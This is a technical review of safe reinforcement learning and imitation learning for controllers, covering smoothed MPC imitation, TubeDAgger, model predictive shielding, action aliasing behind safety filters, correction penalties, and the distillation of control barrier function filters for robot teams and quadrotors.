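A model predictive controller can be hard to imitate. For a linear system with linear limits and a quadratic penalty, the exact MPC solution consists of linear rules, one for each combination of limits that the plan runs up against. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Padmanabhan et al., 2024) gives an example with only two state variables and a ten-step horizon whose solution has 261 pieces. The command changes continuously from one piece to the next, but its slope jumps. A network that puts a boundary slightly in the wrong place applies the wrong correction there, which can make the system unstable.

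They replace each hard limit with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty of −η log(distance to the limit). The penalty grows without bound as the plan approaches the limit, so the optimiser shifts the plan away gradually. This blends the linear pieces into one smooth rule, and the weight η controls how far the blending extends.

Suppose the cart's motor accepts commands up to 1, and the best command without that limit would be v. Ordinary MPC applies v up to 1 and exactly 1 beyond it, with a sharp corner in between. In a simplified version of the barrier method, the optimiser minimises ½(u − v)² − η log(1 − u). With η = 0.01, the commands are:

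| Best command without the limit (v) | Ordinary MPC | With the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The largest change is 0.1, which is √η. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, in general, the difference grows no faster than √η, so a designer can trade a little performance for an expert that is easier to learn.

Smoothness also allows a stronger guarantee for plain copying. Suppose the expert is stable and smooth, and the network is smooth too. If the network closely matches both the expert's commands and their slopes along the expert's own trajectories, its states remain within

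8γε₀ / N

of the expert's at all times, with high probability. Here ε₀/N is the error in the commands after N demonstrations, and γ measures how strongly the expert's system amplifies a disturbance. The network does not have to act during training, and no relabelling is necessary. But the largest error for which the theorem holds shrinks as the slope of the expert's rule changes more abruptly, which is why the sharp corners of ordinary MPC are a problem.

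The barrier keeps the plan strictly inside the limits, but a margin is still needed because the distance from the limits that Pfrommer and colleagues can guarantee is at most η/2, which may be smaller than the copy's deviation. The alternative they tested, averaging the expert's commands over randomly shifted states, can itself violate the limits and requires solving the controller's optimization problem many more times. On their two-variable system, the barrier gave smaller imitation errors than averaging when the smoothing was strong. They did not test the barrier on a larger system.

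### Asking the expert less often

DAgger solves the optimisation problem at every state the learner visits, even where the learner already does well. Several variants call on the expert only when necessary and let it take control then, which also makes training safer. SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict when the learner's action will differ too much from the expert's. LazyDAgger adds a lower threshold for handing control back, so that control does not switch rapidly between the two. Both can interrupt the learner when its action differs from the expert's but is harmless.

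*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) bases the decision on the state instead. Before training, it runs the expert many times and computes a tube that should contain the expert's states at each moment of an episode. The expert takes over when the learner's distance from the tube's centre exceeds a set share of the radius, such as 80%, and hands back control when the distance falls below a smaller share, such as 50%. Only the states where the expert was in control go into the training data.

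The experiments used simulated robots. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning, but the method would work with any expert that can supply an action on request. The table shows the average number of handovers before the learner solved the task, and the median reward of the trained policy.

| Task | Handovers: LazyDAgger | Handovers: TubeDAgger | Reward: LazyDAgger | Reward: TubeDAgger |
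|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 242 | 187 | 8,013 | 7,740 |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | 536 | 84 | 10,197 | 9,135 |
| Double pendulum | 2,327 | 0 | 8,651 | 9,360 |
| Single pendulum | 1,426 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

TubeDAgger needed fewer handovers in every task, but its reward was lower on the two walking robots. Fewer handovers may not mean less work for the expert, since a handover can last many steps. An appendix lists more expert actions for TubeDAgger than for LazyDAgger on both of those robots, though these figures are hard to reconcile with the number of handovers.

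The result depends heavily on the tube's width. If the tube is too narrow, the expert is almost always in control and the method becomes plain copying. If it is too wide, the expert rarely steps in and learning stops early. The program must also track how far into the episode it is, because the tube changes over time. Computing a tube took between ten minutes and three hours. Robust tube MPC already includes a tube, so a designer with such an expert could reuse it, although Lemmel and colleagues did not try this.

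A state inside the tube is familiar to the expert but not necessarily safe, so the method includes an optional check that the tube avoids known hazards. Lemmel and colleagues also propose computing a second tube for the finished policy. If this second tube lies inside the expert's tube at every moment, the policy is as safe as the expert, up to the confidence level of the calculation. The expert tubes in their experiments used a confidence level of 80%, which would be low for a safety certificate.

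## Training a policy behind a safety filter

A policy can also learn its task by trial and error instead of copying an expert, while a safety filter corrects its commands. Training then causes few or no accidents, but the policy may never learn to avoid them on its own.

### Checking that an escape remains

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, describes a filter that looks ahead without having to predict the whole future. It needs an accurate model of a system without randomness, and a backup policy such as braking, which brings the system to a state where it can stay safely for ever. At each step, the shield does the following:

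1. Simulate the action that the learned policy proposes.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the backup policy reaches a safe resting state without passing through an unsafe one, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action.

The safety proof is a short induction. Suppose the backup policy can rescue the system from its current state. If the check succeeds, the backup policy can also rescue it from the next state. If the check fails, the system takes the first step of the current rescue and can still complete the remaining steps. So if the backup policy can rescue the system from its initial state, it can do so from every later state. The check also takes little computation, because it simulates only one course of action and the computation grows in proportion to N.

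Bastani tested the shield on a cart that must move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of vertical. The policy was trained without the shield in runs of 200 steps. In tests of the same length, the unshielded policy was perfectly safe and travelled further than the shielded version. In 1,000-step tests, its safety score fell to essentially zero, while the shielded version stayed at 100%. Because the training runs ended at step 200, they gave the policy no incentive to avoid later falls.

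Bastani defines the safety score as the share of visited states that are safe. A policy that is safe for the first 200 of 1,000 steps would score at least 20%, so the reported figure may instead be the share of whole runs that were safe. Under either measure, the shield prevented failures that a test of the same length as the training runs could not reveal. Bastani added the shield only after training, so the experiment does not show what a policy learns when it trains behind one.

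### Recovering without abandoning the task

A backup policy that only brakes can trap the agent. It stops in front of an obstacle, the learned policy proposes driving on, and the shield brakes again. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the braking with a plan. When the learned policy proposes an action that fails the check, a local planner looks for the actions a₀, …, aₙ that

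maximise Σᵢ γⁱ r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ), with the sum running from i = 0 to n − 1

subject to the condition that the backup policy could still rescue the agent from every state on the way. The agent carries out a₀ and repeats the check at the next step. As in TD-MPC2, a learned value function, Q, estimates the reward after the plan ends. The planner can therefore steer round an obstacle on the side that will be better later, even if the difference lies beyond its horizon. If it finds no plan, the original backup policy takes over. Banerjee and colleagues prove that with unlimited sampling, the reward lost by recovering imperfectly shrinks in proportion to γⁿ.

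The planner also supplies training data. Each time the shield rejects an action, the program stores two records. One pairs the rejected action with a large negative reward, and the other pairs the planner's replacement action with the reward it earned.

The experiments used tree search with a horizon of 5 steps, and the search took about 0.4 seconds each time the shield intervened. The table compares ordinary and dynamic shielding in some of the tasks with moving obstacles. In the gate tasks, the agent must pass through openings in rotating circular walls.

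| Task | Shield calls per episode: ordinary | Dynamic | Return: ordinary | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two-wheeled robot | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One gate, free acceleration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two thick gates, free acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick gates, two-wheeled robot | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

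Across all eight tasks with moving objects, these counts average 90.4 calls for ordinary shielding and 21.3 for dynamic shielding, a reduction of 76%. In many runs with ordinary shielding, the number of calls rose during training because the policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal. Training behind a shield can therefore make a policy more dependent on it. Dynamic shielding reversed this trend in the gate tasks that Banerjee and colleagues plotted over time, but they did not test the policies without the shield.

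### Action aliasing

A filter can also stop a policy from learning at all. In an invented example, a cart near a wall accepts commands from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward). From its current position, any command above 0.2 would cause a collision, so the filter replaces it with 0.2, the closest safe command.

| Proposed command | Executed command | Value with the filter | Value without the filter |
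|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | −100 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 | −100 |

Behind the filter, proposing 0.3 or 1.0 earns the same reward as proposing 0.2, so the reward does not discourage a policy from proposing 1.0. The same problem, action aliasing, left the robots of Gadipudi and colleagues unsafe without their filter. Aliasing can also slow learning. Policies for continuous commands usually improve by following the slope of a critic, a network that estimates the value of each action. The correct slope is zero between 0.2 and 1.0, so it does not show the policy which way to move.

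Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse two ways of building such a filter into training. A designer can treat it as part of the environment, so that the critic evaluates the proposed command and becomes flat, as in the example. The alternative is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only executed commands, and training must pass the slope back through the filter Φ by the chain rule:

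change in value = (slope of the critic at the executed command) × (slope of Φ) × (change in the proposed command)

For the cart, Φ(u) is 0.2 whenever u is above 0.2, so its slope there is 0, which makes the product 0. With several control inputs, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the safety limit is lost. More is lost at a corner where several limits meet.

Markgraf and colleagues conclude that aliasing does more harm when the filter is inside the policy, because the slope is then exactly zero. When the filter is part of the environment, the critic has to learn the flat region from data, and its small errors can leave enough slope to follow. In their experiments with TD3, whose policy outputs a single command for each state, several runs failed to converge with the filter inside the policy, but none did when the filter was treated as part of the environment. For algorithms that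 sample their actions and estimate only the value of states, they prove that both designs produce identical updates.

A policy can fail to learn its task even when the filter is treated as part of the environment. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained policies for a cart and pole behind a filter of this kind, and 4 of 10 runs never learned the task. Those runs had returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one failed run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to one action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the entire range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run. This aliasing depends on how many commands a filter merges into one action. The filter in the study checks only one step ahead, but a lookahead filter can merge just as many. For example, a model predictive shield replaces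 every rejected command with the same backup action.

### Snake with the shield removed

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) directly tests whether policies remain safe without the shield used in training. The agent plays a two-player version of the video game Snake, which it wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. It chooses a direction only at crossings. While it travels between them, the shield calculates the risk of each possible turn in the same way as Pranger and Könighofer's shield. The strict version of the shield has a threshold of 1%.

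Some agents trained without a shield, some with a shield, and some with an "informed" shield, which also gave them a reward of −100 for each blocked turn, the same as for losing the game. The table shows wins in 1,000 games for agents whose rewards encouraged them to cut off the opponent. The shield used in the tests was always the strict one.

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on | Wins lost by removing the shield |
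|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict shield, −100 per blocked turn | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Loose shield (50% risk), −100 per blocked turn | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, none of these agents lost by colliding, so the last column roughly measures how much each agent depended on the shield to avoid crashing. The agent that had crashed many times in training depended on it least. The penalty helped, but recovered less than half of the 172-win gap between ordinary shielded and unshielded training.

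Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty is hard to learn from because it applies to turns that might lead to a crash several steps later, while an unshielded agent experiences the crash itself. Shielded agents also never make the blocked turns, so they don't practice escaping from the positions that follow. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. For a more cautious agent, rewarded mainly for eating apples, training with the strict shield and penalties markedly reduced collisions in tests without the shield, but unshielded training was still better overall.

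### Penalties for corrections

The −100 in Snake is the same for every blocked turn. When commands are continuous, the penalty can depend on how far the filter had to move the command:

reward for training = reward − α ‖proposed command − executed command‖²

For the cart, a proposal of 1.0 now incurs a penalty of 0.64α and a proposal of 0.3 only 0.01α. The penalty turns the flat region into a slope that leads back to 0.2. With a weight of 0.3, all four of Kushwaha and Biron's stalled runs recovered and reached returns of 134 to 137 without violations. A weight of 1 was too strong for one of them, which recovered only partially.

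They also measured how safe such policies are without the filter. The table gives the share of episodes in which the policy broke a limit that the filter normally enforces. Both columns are for soft actor-critic.

| Task | Trained without the filter | Trained with filter and penalty, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, balancing | 32.4% | 29.5% |
| Cart and pole, following a path | 58.0% | 15.3% |
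| Drone in two dimensions, following a path | 39.2% | 2.1% |
| Drone in three dimensions, hovering | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Drone in three dimensions, following a path | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The improvement is large for the drone in two dimensions and almost absent for balancing the pole. Training also applied a second penalty directly to the policy network, but using that penalty without the filter left the policies about as unsafe as ordinary training did. A version based on PPO, which Kushwaha and Biron describe without the penalty on the reward, gained much less. It broke a limit in 37.0% of episodes on the two-dimensional drone path, compared with 40.0% after training without the filter, and it became less safe at hovering in three dimensions. This suggests the penalty on the reward matters more than the filter alone, although the two learning algorithms differ in other ways.

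The penalty needed depends on how strongly the task rewards unsafe behaviour. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that extends slightly beyond the permitted area, so following it perfectly would break a limit. Their filter is a small model predictive controller that predicts 20 steps ahead, similar to the one that checked the flexible arm's commands. The highest possible return on this task is 250.

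| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The penalty weight that gave the best result with the filter on produced a policy that could barely fly without it. At α = 10, the policy flew equally well with or without the filter. Every policy in the study still broke the limits when it flew without the filter, but those trained with heavier penalties did so less often.

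The shape of the penalty may be part of the reason. Its slope is 2α times the size of the correction, so it falls to zero as the command approaches the limit. The penalty therefore lowers the cart's command only to about 0.2, which leaves the policy no margin for its own errors. A network that imitates MPC needs such a margin because it also makes errors.

### Corrected actions and gradients through the filter

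The program can record the corrected command instead of penalising the proposed one, as if the filter were an expert giving a demonstration. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that this is possible only for algorithms that can learn from another policy's actions, which excludes PPO. Recording only corrected commands also leaves a gap in the data. In the cart example, the program would record many good results for 0.2 and none for 1.0, so the critic's estimate for 1.0 would not be based on any recorded results and might be too high. Kushwaha and Biron trained the critic on executed actions and also used the correction penalty. Seven of eight tasks gave the same results as before, but on the eighth, one run in five stalled and broke a protected limit in 92% of its episodes. Training was also about six times slower, because the program had to run the filter for every action the critic evaluated.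 Banerjee and colleagues fill the gap in the data by also storing the rejected action with its negative reward.

Markgraf and colleagues repaired the design in which gradients pass through the filter by adding a term that does not vanish. The simpler version adds the squared size of the correction to the policy's loss, which moves proposals to the edge of the safe region. The other version trains a second critic to predict all future corrections:

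Q_pen(s, u) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ hₖ ]

where hₖ is the penalty for the correction k steps later. This can move the policy away from the edge, because a command that is safe now may still lead to states where the filter must intervene. The second critic worked better for balancing a pendulum, flying a drone and managing a building's energy use. The simpler term worked better in a navigation task where the shortest route runs close to obstacles. With the better of the two, this design matched or exceeded a filter in the environment with penalties on all four tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The filter is part of the policy in this design, so the comparison says little about what would happen without it.

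### Fading the filter out

A designer can also withdraw the filter gradually, for example by letting a growing share of unsafe commands through as training progresses, which breaks the aliasing directly. If the filter corrects the cart's command of 1.0 only 90% of the time, the value of that command falls from 10 to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, while the value of 0.2 stays at 10. The learner then gets a strong signal to prefer 0.2, and by the end of the schedule it trains under the conditions in which it will operate.

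However, the policy learns each of these lessons by having an accident. If it still proposes 20 unsafe commands per episode when the share the filter corrects falls to 90%, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Fading is therefore suitable for a simulator, or for a late stage of training when corrections have become rare. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues mention earlier work that phases the filter out, but neither they nor Könighofer and colleagues tested a schedule. Permitting more risk does not automatically help. In Snake, the loose shield was equally permissive throughout training, and its agent depended on the shield more than the agent trained with the strict shield and the same penalty.

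### The case for keeping the filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dependence on the filter need not be a defect, as all these remedies assume it is. The paper considers a perfect filter, which changes an action if and only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. It proves that a policy that is optimal behind such a filter, and still runs behind it at deployment, earns as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety.

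The filter does not change safe actions, so every safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. Training behind the filter therefore does not rule out any safe policy. The filter also ensures that only safe actions reach the system, so no policy behind it can earn more than the best safe policy. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return among safe policies, and a policy within ε of the best filtered return is also within ε of the best safe return.

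Oh and colleagues tested a filter on a simulated car. It works much like model predictive shielding, with a learned backup policy, and it allowed no violations during training in five runs on each of two tasks. The final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered soft actor-critic and of a standard algorithm for constrained problems. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to two-player games, provided that both players use only safe actions and keep their filters.

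Action aliasing does not contradict the theorem, which is about the best attainable return and assumes that the learning algorithm converges. In the stalled cart-pole runs, a good solution existed but training did not find it. The condition that the filter be perfect is harder to meet. A model predictive shield blocks every action from which its own backup policy cannot recover, even if a better backup policy could. When Bastani removed the part of the backup policy that brings the cart to rest, the cart stayed safe but hardly moved.

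The proof also shows why removing the filter is dangerous. Behind a perfect filter, a cart policy that always proposes 1.0 is as optimal as one that proposes 0.2, so the training objective does not favour the policy that would be safe alone. A correction penalty changes this. The best safe policy needs no corrections, so it incurs no penalty and remains optimal. If a trained policy falls short of the optimum by ε, its expected discounted total of squared corrections can be at most ε/α, because otherwise the penalty alone would exceed ε. Raising α therefore reduces the corrections, provided the policy learns the task equally well. But it does not eliminate them, and exceeding a limit even slightly is a violation.

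If the filter can run during operation, the designer should keep it and train the policy behind the same filter, with a moderate penalty to prevent stalling. Adding a filter only after training lowers performance. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched on the filter for a drone policy trained without one, its score fell from 222.1 to 200.2, while the best policy trained with the filter scored 214.1.

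If the policy must eventually work alone, the record of corrections gives a first estimate of the risk. An episode in which the filter never intervenes would have gone the same way without it. If the filter is reliable, the policy's probability of failure without it is therefore no higher than the share of episodes with at least one correction. In the easiest gate task of Banerjee and colleagues, the policy averages 0.1 shield calls per episode, so at most about 10% of episodes contain a call and could fail with the shield off. The average of 24.2 calls in the hardest task gives no useful limit. A policy with that many corrections needs further training before anyone removes the filter. It can train unshielded in a simulator, which is how the Snake agents best learned to avoid collisions, or training can distill the filter into the policy, as Gadipudi and colleagues do.

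## Distilling a safety filter so that it can be removed

In November 2026, Gadipudi and colleagues published a remedy for the failure they had observed in robots trained behind a filter. They still train the policy behind a filter, but they also teach it to reproduce the filter's corrections in dangerous situations that never occurred during training. Each robot can then act without the filter, using only what it senses nearby.

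### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state of a system. The number is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus a margin of 0.05 m, so that h reaches zero while the robot still has 5 cm to spare. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the theory, which rests on one condition:

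dh/dt ≥ −αh

The gain α determines how fast the system may approach the edge. With a gain of 2 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 m/s when h is 1 m and at up to 0.5 m/s when h is 0.25 m. When h is 0, it must not move any closer. If the robot always obeys the condition, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

A filter built on this condition makes the smallest change to the proposed command that satisfies it:

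minimise ‖u − u_raw‖² subject to a_c · u ≥ b_c for every constraint c

Here u_raw is the command proposed for the whole team. Every obstacle, wall and pair of robots adds constraints, and 20 robots form 190 pairs. If commands set velocities directly, a_c is the gradient of the barrier function h_c, and b_c is −αh_c. If the robot with h = 0.25 m proposes to move at 0.8 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

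This calculation optimises a single step under constraints. It does not search a tree, and unlike model predictive control it does not simulate a sequence of later commands. Any foresight comes from the designer's choice of h and α.

Robots with momentum are harder to protect, because a command sets their acceleration and changes their velocity only gradually. Yaghoubi, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2020), in *Training Neural Network Controllers Using Control Barrier Functions*, explain the usual extension, which defines a second function, ψ = dh/dt + α₁h, and applies the same kind of condition to it, dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ. The robot must then start braking earlier. But if it is already coasting quickly towards an obstacle, every available acceleration may violate the condition. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear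 Systems*, note that conflicting safety and actuator limits can leave such a filter without a solution. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore let their filter break a constraint at a high penalty when robots have momentum.

Training provably causes no collisions in the single-integrator model, where commands set velocities. The proof does not cover the double integrator, where commands set accelerations, but no collisions were recorded in the training runs with either model.

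### Learning only from executed actions

Training with this filter causes two problems. Action aliasing hides the consequences of bad proposals, so an algorithm such as soft actor-critic (SAC) can overvalue them. The filter also keeps near-collisions out of the data, so the policy has no examples of how to escape one. Once the filter is off, a command that violates a constraint can take the robots into states absent from the data.

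Gadipudi and colleagues address the overvalued proposals with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm designed for learning from recorded data. It uses only the corrected commands that the robots executed:

1. A critic Q learns the value of each executed command from the reward and the estimated value V of the next state.
2. V learns a weighted average of Q over the executed commands. Squared errors count 0.7 when Q is above V and 0.3 when it is below, which pulls V towards the better commands. If two equally common commands have values of 0 and 10, V settles at 7.
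3. The policy learns to copy the executed commands, with a weight that grows exponentially with Q − V. Commands that the filter had to correct get up to six times the weight.

The critic has no data on the commands that the filter rejected, but that does no harm here because training only uses the critic's values for commands in the data. Most other algorithms that learn from recorded data also evaluate new commands sampled from the policy. To match what the team would really do, each of those commands would first have to pass through the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues estimate that this would add 8,192 filter calculations, or about 3 seconds, to every training step.

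### Training on artificial near-collisions

To supply the missing situations, they use a procedure called off-support safety-filter distillation (OSFD). "Off-support" means that it covers states outside the recorded data. Each training update includes the following steps:

1. Generate 256 states of the whole team. In 40% of them, place robots within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or one another, heading towards it. Take another 30% from the recorded data, and make the last 30% by randomly shifting recorded positions and velocities.
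2. In each state, let a simple reference controller propose a command that heads for the goal, and let the filter correct it.
3. Train the policy to output the corrected command y, by reducing the loss

L = E[ (1/n) Σᵢ ‖πᵢ(x) − yᵢ(x)‖² / u_max² ]

where n is the number of robots, πᵢ is the policy's command for robot i, and u_max is the largest command allowed. An additional penalty applies when the policy's own command would violate a constraint.

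No robot has to enter these states, even in simulation, because the filter needs only a description of the state to compute its output. DAgger, by contrast, has to let the partly trained policy act. Yaghoubi and colleagues used DAgger in 2020 to train a network on the outputs of a barrier-function filter for a simulated boat, but they did not prove that the network was safe.

The finished policy receives only the robot's own state, the direction of its goal, the distances to the walls, and the obstacles and robots within a sensing radius of 2.5 or 3 m. It cannot reproduce every label exactly, because the right correction for two approaching robots depends on the actions both propose. Safety does not require an exact match, because each pair of robots can split the constraint between them, and they cannot collide if both come close enough to satisfying their halves.

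### From the training loss to a distance

Gadipudi and colleagues connect the loss to the robots' distance from a collision in three steps. The proof for the single integrator needs little more than a geometric series.

Let e be the size of the difference between the team's command π and the filter's answer y. The definition of the loss L gives E[e²] ≤ n · u_max² · L, where the expectation is over the training states.

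**From the command error to the constraint residual.** The residual ν is the amount by which the policy's command violates a constraint, or zero if it does not. If the filter's answer satisfies the constraint, a · y ≥ b, and therefore

b − a · π = (b − a · y) + a · (y − π) ≤ ‖a‖e

The length ‖a‖ is 1 for walls and obstacles and √2 for pairs of robots. The right-hand side also includes the filter's violation wherever the filter had to break the constraint.

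**From the residual to the barrier value.** For the single integrator, the residual is a speed. It measures how much faster the robot approaches the edge of the safe region than the condition permits. Over a time step Δt,

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h − Δt · ν

This holds exactly because a robot moving in a straight line never ends up closer to an obstacle than its initial direction and speed predict. If the residual never exceeds ν̄ and the robot starts in the safe region, adding up the steps gives

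h ≥ −Δt · ν̄ · (1 + (1 − αΔt) + (1 − αΔt)² + …) = −ν̄/α

A collision requires h to fall below −ρ, where ρ is the margin, so no collision can happen while the residual stays below αρ, where α is the gain. The robot near the wall has a gain of 2 per second and a margin of 0.05 m, so any residual below 0.1 m/s is safe.

Suppose its policy makes a decision every 0.05 seconds and is always 0.06 m/s too fast. At the edge of the safe region, each step takes it up to 3 mm into the margin. The condition also requires it to retreat by a tenth of its current depth at each step, so at 30 mm the two effects balance and it goes no deeper. If it were always 0.2 m/s too fast, it could use up the whole margin in seven steps, or 0.35 seconds, but a single step with that error would take it only 10 mm deeper. An occasional large error is therefore less dangerous than a persistent moderate one.

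The experiments with this model used a gain of 3 per second, with a margin of 0.075 m for obstacles and 0.2 m for pairs of robots. These margins allow residuals of up to 0.225 m/s and 0.6 m/s, respectively.

Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, had already proved that a network imitating a sufficiently cautious barrier-function controller leaves the safe region by only a bounded distance. Their proof needs training examples only along the edge of the region, since the system must cross the edge to leave. It also needs a limit on how sharply the network's output can change, which is hard to estimate. The proof of Gadipudi and colleagues does not need that limit. When Cosner, Yue and Ames simulated a pendulum and a car, both systems stayed safe with smaller safety margins than their proof probably requires.

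### The coverage assumption

The distance bound requires a small residual in every state the robots visit, whereas training reduces an average over states that the designer generated. To connect the two, Gadipudi and colleagues assume coverage: at every step, the deployed team is at most C times as likely to be in any set of states as the training distribution is. If the team can reach a kind of state that training never samples, no finite C exists. Under this assumption, for the single integrator,

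P(collision on one constraint at step t) ≤ C · E[ν²] / (αρ)²

E[ν²] is the average of ν² over the training states. With αρ = 0.1 m/s and a root-mean-square residual of 0.01 m/s, the bound is 1% per step for C = 1 and 5% for C = 5.

The bound is too loose to certify a whole episode. A policy trained with five robots and four obstacles had a typical residual of about 0.05 m/s. With the largest values of C measured for this model (0.83 for obstacles and walls, 8 for pairs), the bound is roughly 4% per step for an obstacle and 6% for a pair. Added up over an episode, which can last 1,000 steps, the bounds far exceed 100%. In tests, that policy had collisions in only 0.7% of episodes.

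Gadipudi and colleagues audited 75 trained policies, and the results supported this chain of reasoning. All 724 collisions in the single-integrator tests followed a run of residuals large enough to use up the margin, as the proof requires. Policies with a lower loss also tended to collide less, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical ranking).

But a failure of coverage doesn't show up in the loss. When 16 robots used the policy trained with five robots, they collided in 16.3% of episodes. The loss on the training states was still 0.012, since neither the policy nor those states had changed, but the residual on the states that the robots visited had risen from 0.05 to 0.17 m/s. A designer who changes the size of the team therefore needs to measure the residual again in simulation, which takes little compute because the formula requires no filter calculation.

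The distance bound for the double integrator has an extra term for movement between decisions. At the 0.05-second steps in the experiments, this term can take up most of the margin. In one simulation with a 0.10 m margin, a robot that approached an obstacle sideways came 0.08 to 0.10 m too close. The collision probability bound covers only the single integrator. The component tests and drone flights used the double integrator, so the evidence for their safety is experimental.

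### Results without the filter

The robots in the simulations were discs with a radius of 0.15 m, crossing an arena 10 m wide. They started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side, so their paths met among the obstacles in the middle. The table shows how policies trained with different parts of the method performed without the filter. Training used three robots and four obstacles, with the double integrator and local sensing, and each result covers 300 episodes.

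| Training | 3 robots: episodes with a collision | 3 robots: goals reached | 16 robots: episodes with a collision | 16 robots: goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC only | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| IQL only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

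Learning from executed actions prevented most of the collisions in the training scenes but did not help with 16 robots. Although that test had only two obstacles, the crowding produced many near-collisions of a kind that the data lacked. Distillation did help there. It also eliminated collisions in the training scenes when combined with SAC, so IQL is not essential to that result. IQL outperformed SAC only in the larger team.

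The full method with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, which covered single and double integrators and three combinations of robots and obstacles. A third of the episodes had only one robot. In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, policies that observed the entire scene collided in 7.3% of episodes with the single integrator and 8.3% with the double integrator. All of these collisions were with obstacles. These policies tended to cut through narrow gaps, while the policies with local sensing waited.

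The safety advantage that Gadipudi and colleagues attribute to local sensing seems more likely to come from the design of the network. Their local policy received the barrier value for each nearby object and combined the objects with an attention mechanism, while the other policy received a plain list of positions, sizes and velocities. When they trained the attention network with an unlimited sensing radius, it had no collisions in the same double-integrator setting.

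They then flew the double-integrator policies on small Crazyflie quadrotors without any filter, and 17 of 18 flights finished without contact. Fifteen of those had three drones and two had five, although the policies had trained with only three. In the other flight, obstacles stood in a tight row and two drones met in the central opening. The policy steered them towards each other until they touched, so poor tracking of its commands did not cause the contact. This was the only flight with that layout, so the 17 successes are little evidence of how the policy handles it.

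The conditions were also easier than in the simulation in some ways. The drones flew the simulated paths at reduced scale and half the pace, cameras in the room supplied their positions, and three flights had only virtual obstacles. The policy treated each real obstacle, a bucket with a radius of 0.16 m, as if its radius were 0.30 m. This margin mattered because a drone entered the enlarged area in four flights.

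### Shaping the reward instead

CBF-RL, by Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, also trains behind a barrier-function filter and removes it afterwards. It relies on the reward to teach the policy what the filter does, by adding

min(a · u_raw − b, 0) + exp(−‖u_raw − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

The first part penalises a proposal by the amount it violates the constraint. The second part penalises the size of the filter's correction, but never by more than 1, so this part cannot outweigh the reward for the task when a proposal needs a very large correction. Yang and colleagues tested the method in 1,000 random environments on a single simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles.

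| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and added reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Added reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

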